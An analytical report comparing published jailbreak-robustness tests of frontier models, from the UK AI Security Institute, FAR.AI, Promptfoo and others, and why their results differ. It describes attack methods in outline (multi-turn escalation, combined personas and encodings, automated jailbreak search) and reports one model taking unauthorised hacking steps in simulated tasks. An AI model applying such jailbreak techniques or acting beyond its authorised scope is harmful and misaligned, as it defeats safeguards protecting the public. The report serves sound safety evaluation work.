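Independent testers have reached opposite results on two of OpenAI's models. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and the one in GPT-5.5 took six hours to find. FAR.AI tried 1,500 jailbreaks on GPT-5.5 and on GPT-5.6 Sol, and none met its threshold for a universal jailbreak. The institute had experts develop new attacks for each system, while FAR.AI ran a fixed set of known techniques.

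### Measuring robustness in expert hours

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests in which staff pose as attackers and try to get answers that break a developer's policies. They count a jailbreak as universal if it works across a range of malicious requests and the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. By December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

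Since every system eventually failed, the institute compares them by how long its experts needed.

| What differs | Quicker to jailbreak | Slower to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
| Two subjects on one model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
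| Open or closed weights | 20 minutes (open) | 5 hours (closed) |

The first row shows the 40-fold difference that the institute highlights. On the earlier model, a tester exploited a publicly known weakness and got answers to 98% of the biological misuse requests. The later model required a new, complex attack, which got answers to 89% of the requests.

Search times also depend on luck. If two systems were equally hard to jailbreak, and each search had the same constant chance of success per hour, the probability that one search would take at least $r$ times as long as the other would be

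$$\frac{2}{1+r}.$$

That probability is about 5% for a 42-fold difference (seven hours against ten minutes) and 18% for a tenfold one. The 42-fold difference is therefore fairly good evidence that the later model was harder to jailbreak, but a tenfold difference between two single searches is weaker. The institute also chose which pairs to publish, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects, so the first row doesn't show that safeguards in general improved about 40-fold in six months.

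The times are for experts, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. It doesn't name the models, so readers can't compare the times with the scores in the models' system cards.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are hard to defend because users can cheaply retrain them not to refuse requests and can switch off any filters. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

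The AI Security Institute also used results from a public competition to attack AI agents to check whether more capable models resist attacks better. Scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2=0.097$). That fits Davies's account that robustness has come mainly from companies' investment in defences.

### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

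OpenAI gave the institute a set of malicious cybersecurity requests to test on GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says that the institute's experts found a jailbreak that worked on every request, including in tasks where the model acted as an agent over many turns. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. OpenAI chose the requests itself, so there can be little dispute that they were forbidden.

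OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The test therefore shows that an earlier version failed, but not whether the final one would have stopped the same attack.

The institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI changed the safeguards between rounds. The testers had grey-box access and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy. They found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long agent tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and the jailbroken model seemed to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks.

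OpenAI's own 0% on CyberGym came from retesting one known jailbreak, whereas the institute's experts kept finding new ones.

Some of OpenAI's other figures fit the institute's results better. On deliberately difficult cases, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology conversations but only 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity ones, though the two sets may not be equally hard. The institute's reported successes on GPT-5.6 were also in cybersecurity.

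### What close access allows

In earlier work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute's testers unreleased safeguard prototypes and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. It also switched off selected defences during testing so that the testers could attack individual parts of the system.

Anthropic has worked similarly with the institute and with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government teams found universal jailbreaks that disguised harmful text in ways tailored to Anthropic's defences. They also built a system that improves attacks automatically and used it to turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic says it used the findings to improve its filters.

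In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced another automated technique, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If such tools become widely available, the hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model will be a less useful measure of its robustness.

### Fewer government results for newer models

The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but not for jailbreaks. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examines whether the model takes unauthorised hacking steps when a user asks it only to complete a cybersecurity test. Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute turned off Astra's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt by itself, so the result doesn't show how well the complete product resists attackers.

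The jailbreak red-teaming section of OpenAI's Astra card describes work by four private firms and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but no test by the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test either company's new models. According to Kelly, it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

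If that continues, the public will depend more on tests that the developers commission, such as the four firms' work on Astra. Without a comparable round of government testing, readers can't tell whether the institute's experts would still find a universal jailbreak within hours.

SecureBio ran a simpler test of whether Astra's safeguards refused harmful biology requests and allowed harmless ones. OpenAI ran its own biology tests on the same two models. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model handled correctly.

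| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe requests | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: dual-use requests | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| SecureBio: requests it says models should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| OpenAI: harmless requests | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

OpenAI and SecureBio both found that Astra refuses more harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, and slightly more harmless ones. But Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, while OpenAI measured failure rates of 0.2% and 3.0%.

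OpenAI tested the model's own responses, whereas SecureBio tested a version with safeguards, which should have refused more, if anything. Differences in the requests probably explain much of the gap, since SecureBio may want models to refuse some questions that OpenAI allows. SecureBio had also noted in its GPT-5.6 Sol assessment that the answers that got through varied considerably in risk.

### FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations

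FAR.AI tested what an attacker without inside information could do by combining known techniques. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. Twenty-three of these carry the forbidden request itself, for example by placing it inside a document the model has to complete. The others add something to the attack, such as a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. There are more than 100 million valid ways to combine them.

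The researchers sampled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more from techniques that tend to work. They sent all of these static attacks through the companies' commercial APIs.

The test used 360 forbidden requests, with 72 in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Half openly stated a harmful aim. The other half were technical questions with few legitimate uses. Two outside experts rated each of these technical questions, and they disagreed more about the ones on chemistry and explosives, some of which might have an innocent purpose.

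Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues tested them in three stages:

1. Each combination faced eight requests per subject and had to succeed on at least four.
2. Those that passed faced 24 new requests in that subject and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The survivors faced all 72 requests. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

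The first stage would have eliminated few universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak that worked on 75% of a subject's requests would have had about a 97% chance of working on at least four of eight.

A jailbreak had to be universal in only one subject to count in these results from July 2026:

| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random | Universal, out of 500 expert | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
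| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert hadn't tailored the attacks to any particular model, so someone with similar experience could expect to jailbreak either model within a few tries, and $58 and $278 probably overestimate that person's costs. But both estimates assume access to FAR.AI's software, and Timm and colleagues recommend using them to compare models rather than as actual prices.

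The differences between models are too large to attribute to chance or to the settings. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol even had a slight disadvantage in the first stage, because they ran at medium reasoning while the other two ran at high, and more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

A newer model wasn't always safer. The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had a similar or higher number of them in the other four subjects.

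Some combinations could still be universal jailbreaks even though a random sample of 1,000 contained none. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that share would amount to at least 300,000 jailbreaks. FAR.AI's grader may also have missed some in the sample.

Other testers have had more success with the models that passed. Besides the institute's results on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, Franco's adaptive attacks got harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. FAR.AI had also found no universal jailbreaks in its test of Opus 4.8. But Franco counted successes on individual requests, so that study doesn't show that either Claude model had a universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's definition.

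### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI uses these tests to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the types in FAR.AI's collection should reliably produce usable help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't meet the standard.

Timm and colleagues chose a low bar on purpose. They say that meeting it doesn't guarantee security, whereas failing it shows that a model lacks defences that other companies already use. They recommend several layers:

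- monitoring the model's hidden reasoning and internal activity
- separate filters on the input and the output
- training that stops users from overriding a developer's instructions
- tests of combined jailbreaks, as well as of each technique by itself

The strongest argument for a low bar is that failing it is hard to excuse. A company can't reasonably say it was unable to stop published jailbreaks that two competitors had stopped, though it can reasonably say that no model withstands months of expert attack.

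However, developers can train against a fixed collection of attacks. FAR.AI shares the full details with them so that they can fix weaknesses, and a model could come to pass version 1.0 while remaining weak against other techniques. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, and to add major new models to the leaderboard as companies release them. Future versions may include adaptive attacks.

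*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues for a common standard in its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses could switch to Grok 4.5. This argument is strongest when the less protected model is just as capable. If the best-defended model is also the most capable, its safeguards still keep its most dangerous abilities away from attackers for a time. The AI Security Institute makes this point in its trends report and adds that the delay gives governments and defenders time to prepare.

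### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. They relaxed some of the filters outside the models to let the tests run, so the results mainly describe the trained models.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with its own version of StrongREJECT. It selected 60 questions on subjects its policies prohibit and applied about 20 attack variations to each. The score, goodness@0.1, depends only on the worst 10% of answers to each question, which is two answers when there are 20 variations.

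Both Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of this difference came from grading errors. The automatic grader often marked an answer as harmful when the model had declined indirectly or steered the user towards something legal, and this happened more often with the Claude models.

The choice of score magnified the effect of such mistakes. Suppose a model gives 20 safe answers to a question and the grader wrongly gives one of them the maximum score for harm. The model's average would still be 0.95, but its goodness@0.1 would be 0.5, because the misgraded answer is one of only two that count toward it.

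OpenAI had an interest in its own models looking better, so the result is more credible because it published a correction in Anthropic's favour. OpenAI still found that both Claude models were most vulnerable when an attacker reworded a harmful request as a question about history, which o3 resisted better. The Claude models also answered a few of the plain requests. Some of those answers may reflect differences between the two companies' policies, since OpenAI chose the questions to match its own policies.

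In a few cases, the Claude models resisted requests in less common languages, apparently because they hadn't understood them. This resistance may not last, because a more capable model might understand such a request and answer it.

The second jailbreak test used a harmless task. OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor without revealing the answer, then tried to persuade it to reveal the answer. o3 and o4-mini did very well. Surprisingly, Sonnet 4 without reasoning did better than Opus 4 with reasoning. Extended thinking had helped Opus 4 resist known jailbreaks in Anthropic's own StrongREJECT test, but the tutor test provides no evidence that it helps against ordinary persuasion.

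In its half of the exchange, Anthropic mainly tested how models behave in difficult simulated situations, often over long conversations. VentureBeat reported that reasoning models were generally robust and could resist jailbreaks. Anthropic's tests covered much more than jailbreaks, so they don't provide a score for o3 that is comparable to OpenAI's scores for Claude.

OpenAI warned against treating the exchange as an exact comparison, partly because each company knew its own models much better.

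### Quick tests by security companies

Security companies often publish jailbreak results within a day of a model's release. They sell testing tools or protection, so alarming results can bring them customers.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* describes three independent tests of the model. In two of them, NeuralTrust and Tenable got GPT-5 to explain how to make a petrol bomb by approaching the subject gradually, NeuralTrust over three messages and Tenable over four. These results show that GPT-5's refusals could fail, but they are little evidence of how often or how badly, because each test obtained only one piece of widely available information.

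The third company, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and published scores on which higher is better.

| Category | No safety instructions | Basic safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Safety | 13.6% | 57.1% |
| Business alignment | 1.7% | 43% |

Higher SPLX scores are better, unlike attack success rates, so 2.4% means that GPT-5 did extremely badly by SPLX's measure. Only part of the test concerns jailbreaks as defined here, since business alignment is about whether a model suits a company's purposes. SC Media's account doesn't name the grader or explain how SPLX calculated the scores.

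According to the same article, OpenAI's system card showed GPT-5 performing about as well as o3 on StrongREJECT, and internal and outside testers had spent about 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5. SPLX's and OpenAI's scores are too far apart to be measuring the same thing. GPT-5 also improved greatly when given a basic set of instructions, which suggests that the first column of SPLX's results is for an unusually exposed version of the model.

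Promptfoo tested GPT-5.2 with its own open-source tool on 11 December 2025, starting within half an hour of the model's release. The test covered 43 risk categories and took about 30 minutes on a laptop. Promptfoo first ran it with reasoning switched off, then repeated it later that day at a low reasoning level.

| Attack | Success, reasoning off | Success, low reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, over several messages | 78.5% | 61.8% |
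| Single message | 61.0% | 55.1% |
| Plain request, no jailbreak | 4.3% | 5.2% |

The large gap between plain requests and jailbreaks is convincing, because Promptfoo started from the same underlying requests. The absolute rates are harder to interpret. Promptfoo counted an attack as successful if any of its prompts got a forbidden answer, and the first test used 4,229 prompts for 615 attacks, or about seven each. If seven independent prompts each had a 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 79% of the time:

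$$1-0.8^7\approx0.79.$$

An AI grader decided whether each answer clearly broke OpenAI's policies, and people also reviewed the most serious categories. Promptfoo didn't publish an error rate for the grader. The categories range from chemical weapons to profanity, and the published examples include an insulting poem about Elon Musk and instructions for making an illegal drug. At the low reasoning level, attacks succeeded 87% of the time for profanity and 100% for impersonation, so milder categories raised the overall rate.

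Promptfoo also quoted GPT-5.1 Instant's StrongREJECT score of 0.976 from OpenAI's card, compared with 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant. OpenAI acknowledged a regression in some cases involving illicit activity. Because both scores come from the same card, they are better evidence of a decline than Promptfoo's own test, which didn't include GPT-5.1.

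## Why do the figures differ, and what part does the choice of attacks play?

Much of the disagreement arises because testers measure different things. For GPT-5.2, a difference in the number of tries behind each verdict could explain most of the gap between OpenAI's figure and one of Promptfoo's. The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol differed in several conditions at once. The two testers who disagree most about that model, the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, are both independent of OpenAI, so independence alone doesn't explain the gap between them. The table describes the tests and lists FAR.AI's under Timm and colleagues.

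| Model and tester | Requests | Attack | Attempts | Target | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, OpenAI | Forbidden-content examples, with the easiest removed | Known jailbreaks | Apparently one verdict per prompt | GPT-5.2 Instant | OpenAI's policy graders | 12.2% unsafe |
| GPT-5.2, Promptfoo | 43 risk categories | Single-message, and adaptive over several messages | About seven prompts per attack, any success counts | API model, reasoning off | AI grader, with some human review | 61.0% and 78.5% success |
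| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI | Realistic harmful scenarios | Adaptive, over several messages | A range of budgets | Model without the full safeguards | Unnamed; scores meaningful help with harm | Chart: similar to GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AI Security Institute, as told by OpenAI | Cybersecurity, including long agent tasks | New attacks by experts | Several rounds, often hours per jailbreak | Product safeguards, with grey-box access | Not described | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
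| GPT-5.6 Sol, Timm and colleagues | 360, in five subjects | 1,500 static combinations | Each combination first faced 40 requests | Public API | Three scores from GPT-5.4-mini | No universal jailbreak |

### GPT-5.2: one try against seven

OpenAI's score of 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant means that 12.2% of the jailbroken prompts got unsafe help. Promptfoo's attacks had about seven prompts each, and only one had to work. If each prompt had an independent 12.2% chance, at least one would work 60% of the time:

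$$1-0.878^7\approx0.60.$$

Promptfoo's single-message attacks succeeded 61.0% of the time, and the counting rule alone could explain the gap between that figure and OpenAI's. But that is close to the largest effect the rule could have. If each request either always succeeded or always failed, seven tries would still give 12.2%, and something else would have to explain the gap. Promptfoo didn't publish a success rate per prompt, which would help show how much of the gap comes from the counting rule.

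Even on the generous assumption, the difference in counting doesn't explain about 18 points of the adaptive attack's 78.5% success rate. Adapting to the model's answers is a plausible cause, but the requests and graders also differed.

OpenAI had also made its test harder by removing the StrongREJECT examples that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. It did this because the full set was highly saturated. If it had removed three quarters of the examples, for instance, a score of 0.878 on the rest would equal 0.97 on the full set, which is what o3 scored in April 2025. The filtering helps explain how StrongREJECT could be saturated while GPT-5.2 Instant still had room to improve, but not why GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant in the same table. OpenAI attributed some of the newer model's errors to the grader.

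Promptfoo's requests were broader, with 18 of its 43 categories covering matters other than harmful content, such as bias, hallucination and political opinions. A failure in those categories may be a real fault, but it often isn't a jailbreak in the sense of getting the model to give help it is meant to refuse.

The two companies may also have tested different models. Promptfoo used the API model gpt-5.2 with reasoning off, which may differ from the Instant version in ChatGPT. In its later run with low reasoning, attacks succeeded less often even though Promptfoo used a third more prompts. Promptfoo says its adaptive strategies made more attempts against the more resistant model, so reasoning might have lowered the success rate further if both runs had used the same number of prompts.

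### GPT-5.6 Sol: two independent testers, opposite results

The institute showed that universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 existed. This is consistent with Timm and colleagues' finding that such jailbreaks were rare or absent among combinations of known static techniques.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that an attacker who samples combinations from FAR.AI's toolkit would need to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. The institute's experts often needed only hours, but this doesn't contradict the estimate, which doesn't cover the cost to an expert who designs a new attack.

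At least four conditions differed between the tests:

- **Attack:** the institute's experts could develop attacks in response to the defences, whereas FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance.
- **Access:** the experts had grey-box access, while FAR.AI saw only what an ordinary API customer sees.
- **Task:** some of the institute's jailbreaks worked through long agent tasks. FAR.AI sent one message, sometimes with scripted follow-ups.
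- **Date:** the institute attacked versions that OpenAI was still repairing. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, just after OpenAI published the system card and had worked to fix the reported jailbreaks.

No published test varies one of these four conditions while holding the others fixed, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The type of attack is probably the most important. Timm and colleagues themselves write that static attacks tend to plateau against the most robust models, where methods that search against the live target can be particularly effective. The repairs probably matter less, because the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. The two testers' results differed in the same way for GPT-5.5, so the difference is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one model.

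The role of close access is the hardest to judge. The experts must have saved time by seeing which classifier had fired, but it's unclear whether they would have needed days or months without that information. Timing the same experts again with ordinary access to the released product would answer that.

OpenAI's multi-turn test can't be used to decide between the two outside results, because it leaves out most of the safeguards that the institute and FAR.AI had to get past.

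### DeepSeek-R1: what "comparable" means

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025. In the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and said that adding its own filters improved it. Outside results appear far worse. Cisco, the networking company, reported in January 2025 that an automated attack had succeeded on all 50 of the HarmBench requests it tested. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, reported in September 2025 that a later version, R1-0528, complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models.

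The choice of comparison explains part of this. In Cisco's test, GPT-4o failed on 86% of the same requests, so R1 could do about as well as GPT-4o and still fail almost every time. CAISI compared R1-0528 with newer American models. The filters matter too, since anyone can run an open-weight model without them. The three tests also used different requests, attacks and graders, and two versions of R1, so we can't tell how much each of these contributed to the remaining differences. The two outside testers broadly agree here.

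### The reasons developers give

OpenAI most often cites saturation as its reason for changing its tests. It gave this reason for filtering StrongREJECT, moving to harder content tests and retiring two prompt-injection tests. The reasoning is sound, since a developer can't learn what to fix from a test that every model passes. But a harder replacement can introduce bias, as the static Astra test did against older models.

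Developers also need some continuity, or they can't tell whether a model has improved. OpenAI repeated July's multi-turn jailbreak test for *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card covering the versions released in ChatGPT that August, and described the test in almost the same words. It ran all its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting each model would use in the product, because most use happens at that setting, and ran its capability tests at the highest. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this choice probably lowered OpenAI's safety scores, if it affected them at all. Developers can also use old attacks as regression tests. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra to make sure they no longer worked.

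Another reason is the danger of helping attackers. OpenAI based its public account of the GPT-5.6 safeguards on an internal report and left out details that attackers could use. It built six test tasks around new kinds of biological threat and reported that its safeguards caught 93.5% of key prompts from red-teamers attempting them, but it shared the underlying scenarios only with selected outsiders. The secrecy is reasonable for biological weapons, but it gives readers almost no way to judge how hard the prompts were to catch.

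A developer could publish some details of its test attacks and share the rest only with certain groups. Timm and colleagues removed some details of successful jailbreaks from their public report, but offer the full version to governments, safety institutes, developers and established researchers who request it.

Developers put so much effort into universal jailbreaks because of their threat models. OpenAI reasons about biology much as it does about long cyberattacks. It hypothesizes that someone building a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help at several stages, so frequent refusals and account bans would slow that person down even if a single answer got past the safeguards. The argument is weaker for harms that need only one answer, such as a convincing threat or a short piece of malicious code, and a search for universal jailbreaks isn't designed to measure those.

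Cost is mainly a reason independent testers give for leaving out adaptive attacks. OpenAI's automated search on GPT-5.6 was so large that a shortage of computing power is unlikely to be why the company's public jailbreak results are so brief.

### The incentives critics point to

A developer that designs, runs and publishes its own test has an interest in the result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the history of this practice in other industries. Outside tests don't fully solve the problem, because testers who need non-public access usually get it through individual contracts, and the developer can strongly influence when they test, what they cover and what they publish. Readers of public documents often can't tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad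 result.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has already selected. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could benefit from more auditing, which is a reason to check their argument.

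In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI makes the narrower complaint that developers have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with its predecessor. Such a comparison can show improvement, but not whether the model is secure or how it compares with a competitor's. The complaint applies to OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which compare GPT models only with other GPT models.

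None of this proves that a company chose a weak attack to get a good score, and some of OpenAI's choices suggest that it cared about more than appearances. It removed the easy examples from StrongREJECT, published regressions, and disclosed that government experts had found universal jailbreaks in every round.

There is better evidence that developers control what the public learns. Through October 2026, the AI Security Institute's blog lists no post about its safeguard tests of GPT-5.6, so the main public account of them is one paragraph in OpenAI's system card. That paragraph is frank, but it doesn't give the number of jailbreaks or how long each took to develop. It also doesn't explain how OpenAI and the institute agreed on what to publish.

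### Training on attacks like those in the test

Developers should train models on known attacks, because that is how they fix weaknesses. But testing those models on similar attacks can overstate their robustness. A model might learn to recognise one attacker's habits, such as a favourite way of disguising requests, and then score well on new prompts from that attacker while remaining vulnerable to other attackers.

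"Held-out" can mean two different things. For GPT-5.6's biology refusals, OpenAI tested on prompts that included held-out synthetic data, meaning examples kept out of training, but these could still closely resemble the training examples. For the static Astra test, OpenAI held out a whole attacker. This is a much better check because the model could not have learned that attacker's patterns from its training data.

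It answers only part of the objection, though, because OpenAI's combined scores don't show whether Astra did worse against the new attacker than against familiar ones. OpenAI could easily publish the two scores separately without revealing any attack.

Both groups of attackers also targeted earlier GPT models, so their attacks may probe many of the same weaknesses. Because the prompts were fixed, the held-out attacker couldn't look for weaknesses that the training had left or created in Astra.

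The multi-turn test addresses more of these concerns because its attackers were held out and could adapt to Astra. But they came from OpenAI's own red-teaming exercises, so they may share the blind spots of the people who planned the training. An outside team that had never seen OpenAI's attacks would provide a stronger test, which is one reason the institute's results are valuable.

The overlap looks closer in OpenAI's tests of prompt injection. OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red's evaluations to measure the result. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The 99.79% figure mostly measures resistance to the kind of attacker Astra was trained against, though the improvement may well be real, and OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan on an outside test.

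### Repairs before publication

Suppose outside testers find eight jailbreaks in one company's model and none in another's, and the first company fixes all eight before release. Both companies can truthfully report that they know of no working jailbreak, although the first model was much easier to break and may have more weaknesses of the same kind.

OpenAI's reporting on GPT-5.6 partly avoids this problem. OpenAI published the success rates of its own best automated attack before and after the final repairs. The earlier rate is the better guide to how the safeguards would do against a new attack. However, OpenAI didn't say how many of the findings from its private testing firms it had repaired.

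Developers have good reasons to fix jailbreaks before reporting results. Publishing a working attack while millions of people use the product would be reckless, and testers report jailbreaks so that companies can fix them. But readers lose information when a developer leaves out the history of those jailbreaks and repairs. A developer could safely publish the number of jailbreaks found, how long each took to find and the share that still worked after the first repair.

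Repairs also depend on somebody reporting the jailbreak. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. If so, a developer's list of known jailbreaks will mostly come from its own staff and the testers it invites. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which regularly finds jailbreaks, so it has both direct experience of the problem and an interest in better treatment for those who report them.

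### Biases in outside tests

Independent testers have their own reasons to prefer some results, since a successful attack on a new model attracts attention and a failed one may never be published. Published jailbreaks, taken together, therefore make models look less robust than they are. FAR.AI is a useful exception because it planned the same test for every model and published the results for the two that resisted every attack.

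Security companies also have something to sell. Promptfoo ended its GPT-5.2 assessment by recommending that readers run their own attacks with its tool and inviting them to request the full report. But the tool is open source and Promptfoo published its settings, so readers can repeat the test. This makes Promptfoo's results easier to check than those from OpenAI's private tests.

Testing a model without its outer safeguards can also make a product look weaker than it is, even if the results are accurate for the model itself. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its API-level safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the protected version refused one task outright, while the unprotected version occasionally included potentially hazardous information in its answers.

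An API test can include safeguards beyond the model's own training. Timm and colleagues attacked the models through the companies' commercial APIs, where providers usually run such defences. But a chat app may add further protection, such as a system prompt, and a company can remove an account that keeps sending attacks. A short API test by a new customer would miss much of that.

### What the rules require

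Developers have few legal duties to describe their jailbreak tests in detail. Current rules rely heavily on safety frameworks, in which companies explain how they will identify and control severe risks. The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks.

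The EU code addresses jailbreaks more directly. It calls for safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. Under the code, evaluators should also get as much out of a model as misusers realistically could. Signatories report their evaluations to the AI Office, but the public may receive only a summary. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including summaries of their assessment of catastrophic risks and of the role of outside evaluators.

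STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard that researchers proposed in August 2025, goes into more detail about how to describe a test. Its first version covers tests of chemical and biological capability rather than jailbreak tests, which measure how hard it is to make a model do something forbidden. Developers could still use much of STREAM's approach to report jailbreak results.

None of the three sets a minimum attack strength, such as an adaptive attacker or a minimum number of attempts or expert hours. The EU code comes closest by referring to realistic misusers, but it leaves the developer and the AI Office to decide what is realistic.

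How much SB 53 requires of a company therefore depends largely on what the company has promised in its own framework. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and vague wording often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Regulators would struggle to fine a developer for using a weak attack if it had promised only "appropriate" testing, but they could check a promise of 1,000 hours of adaptive attacks by outside experts.
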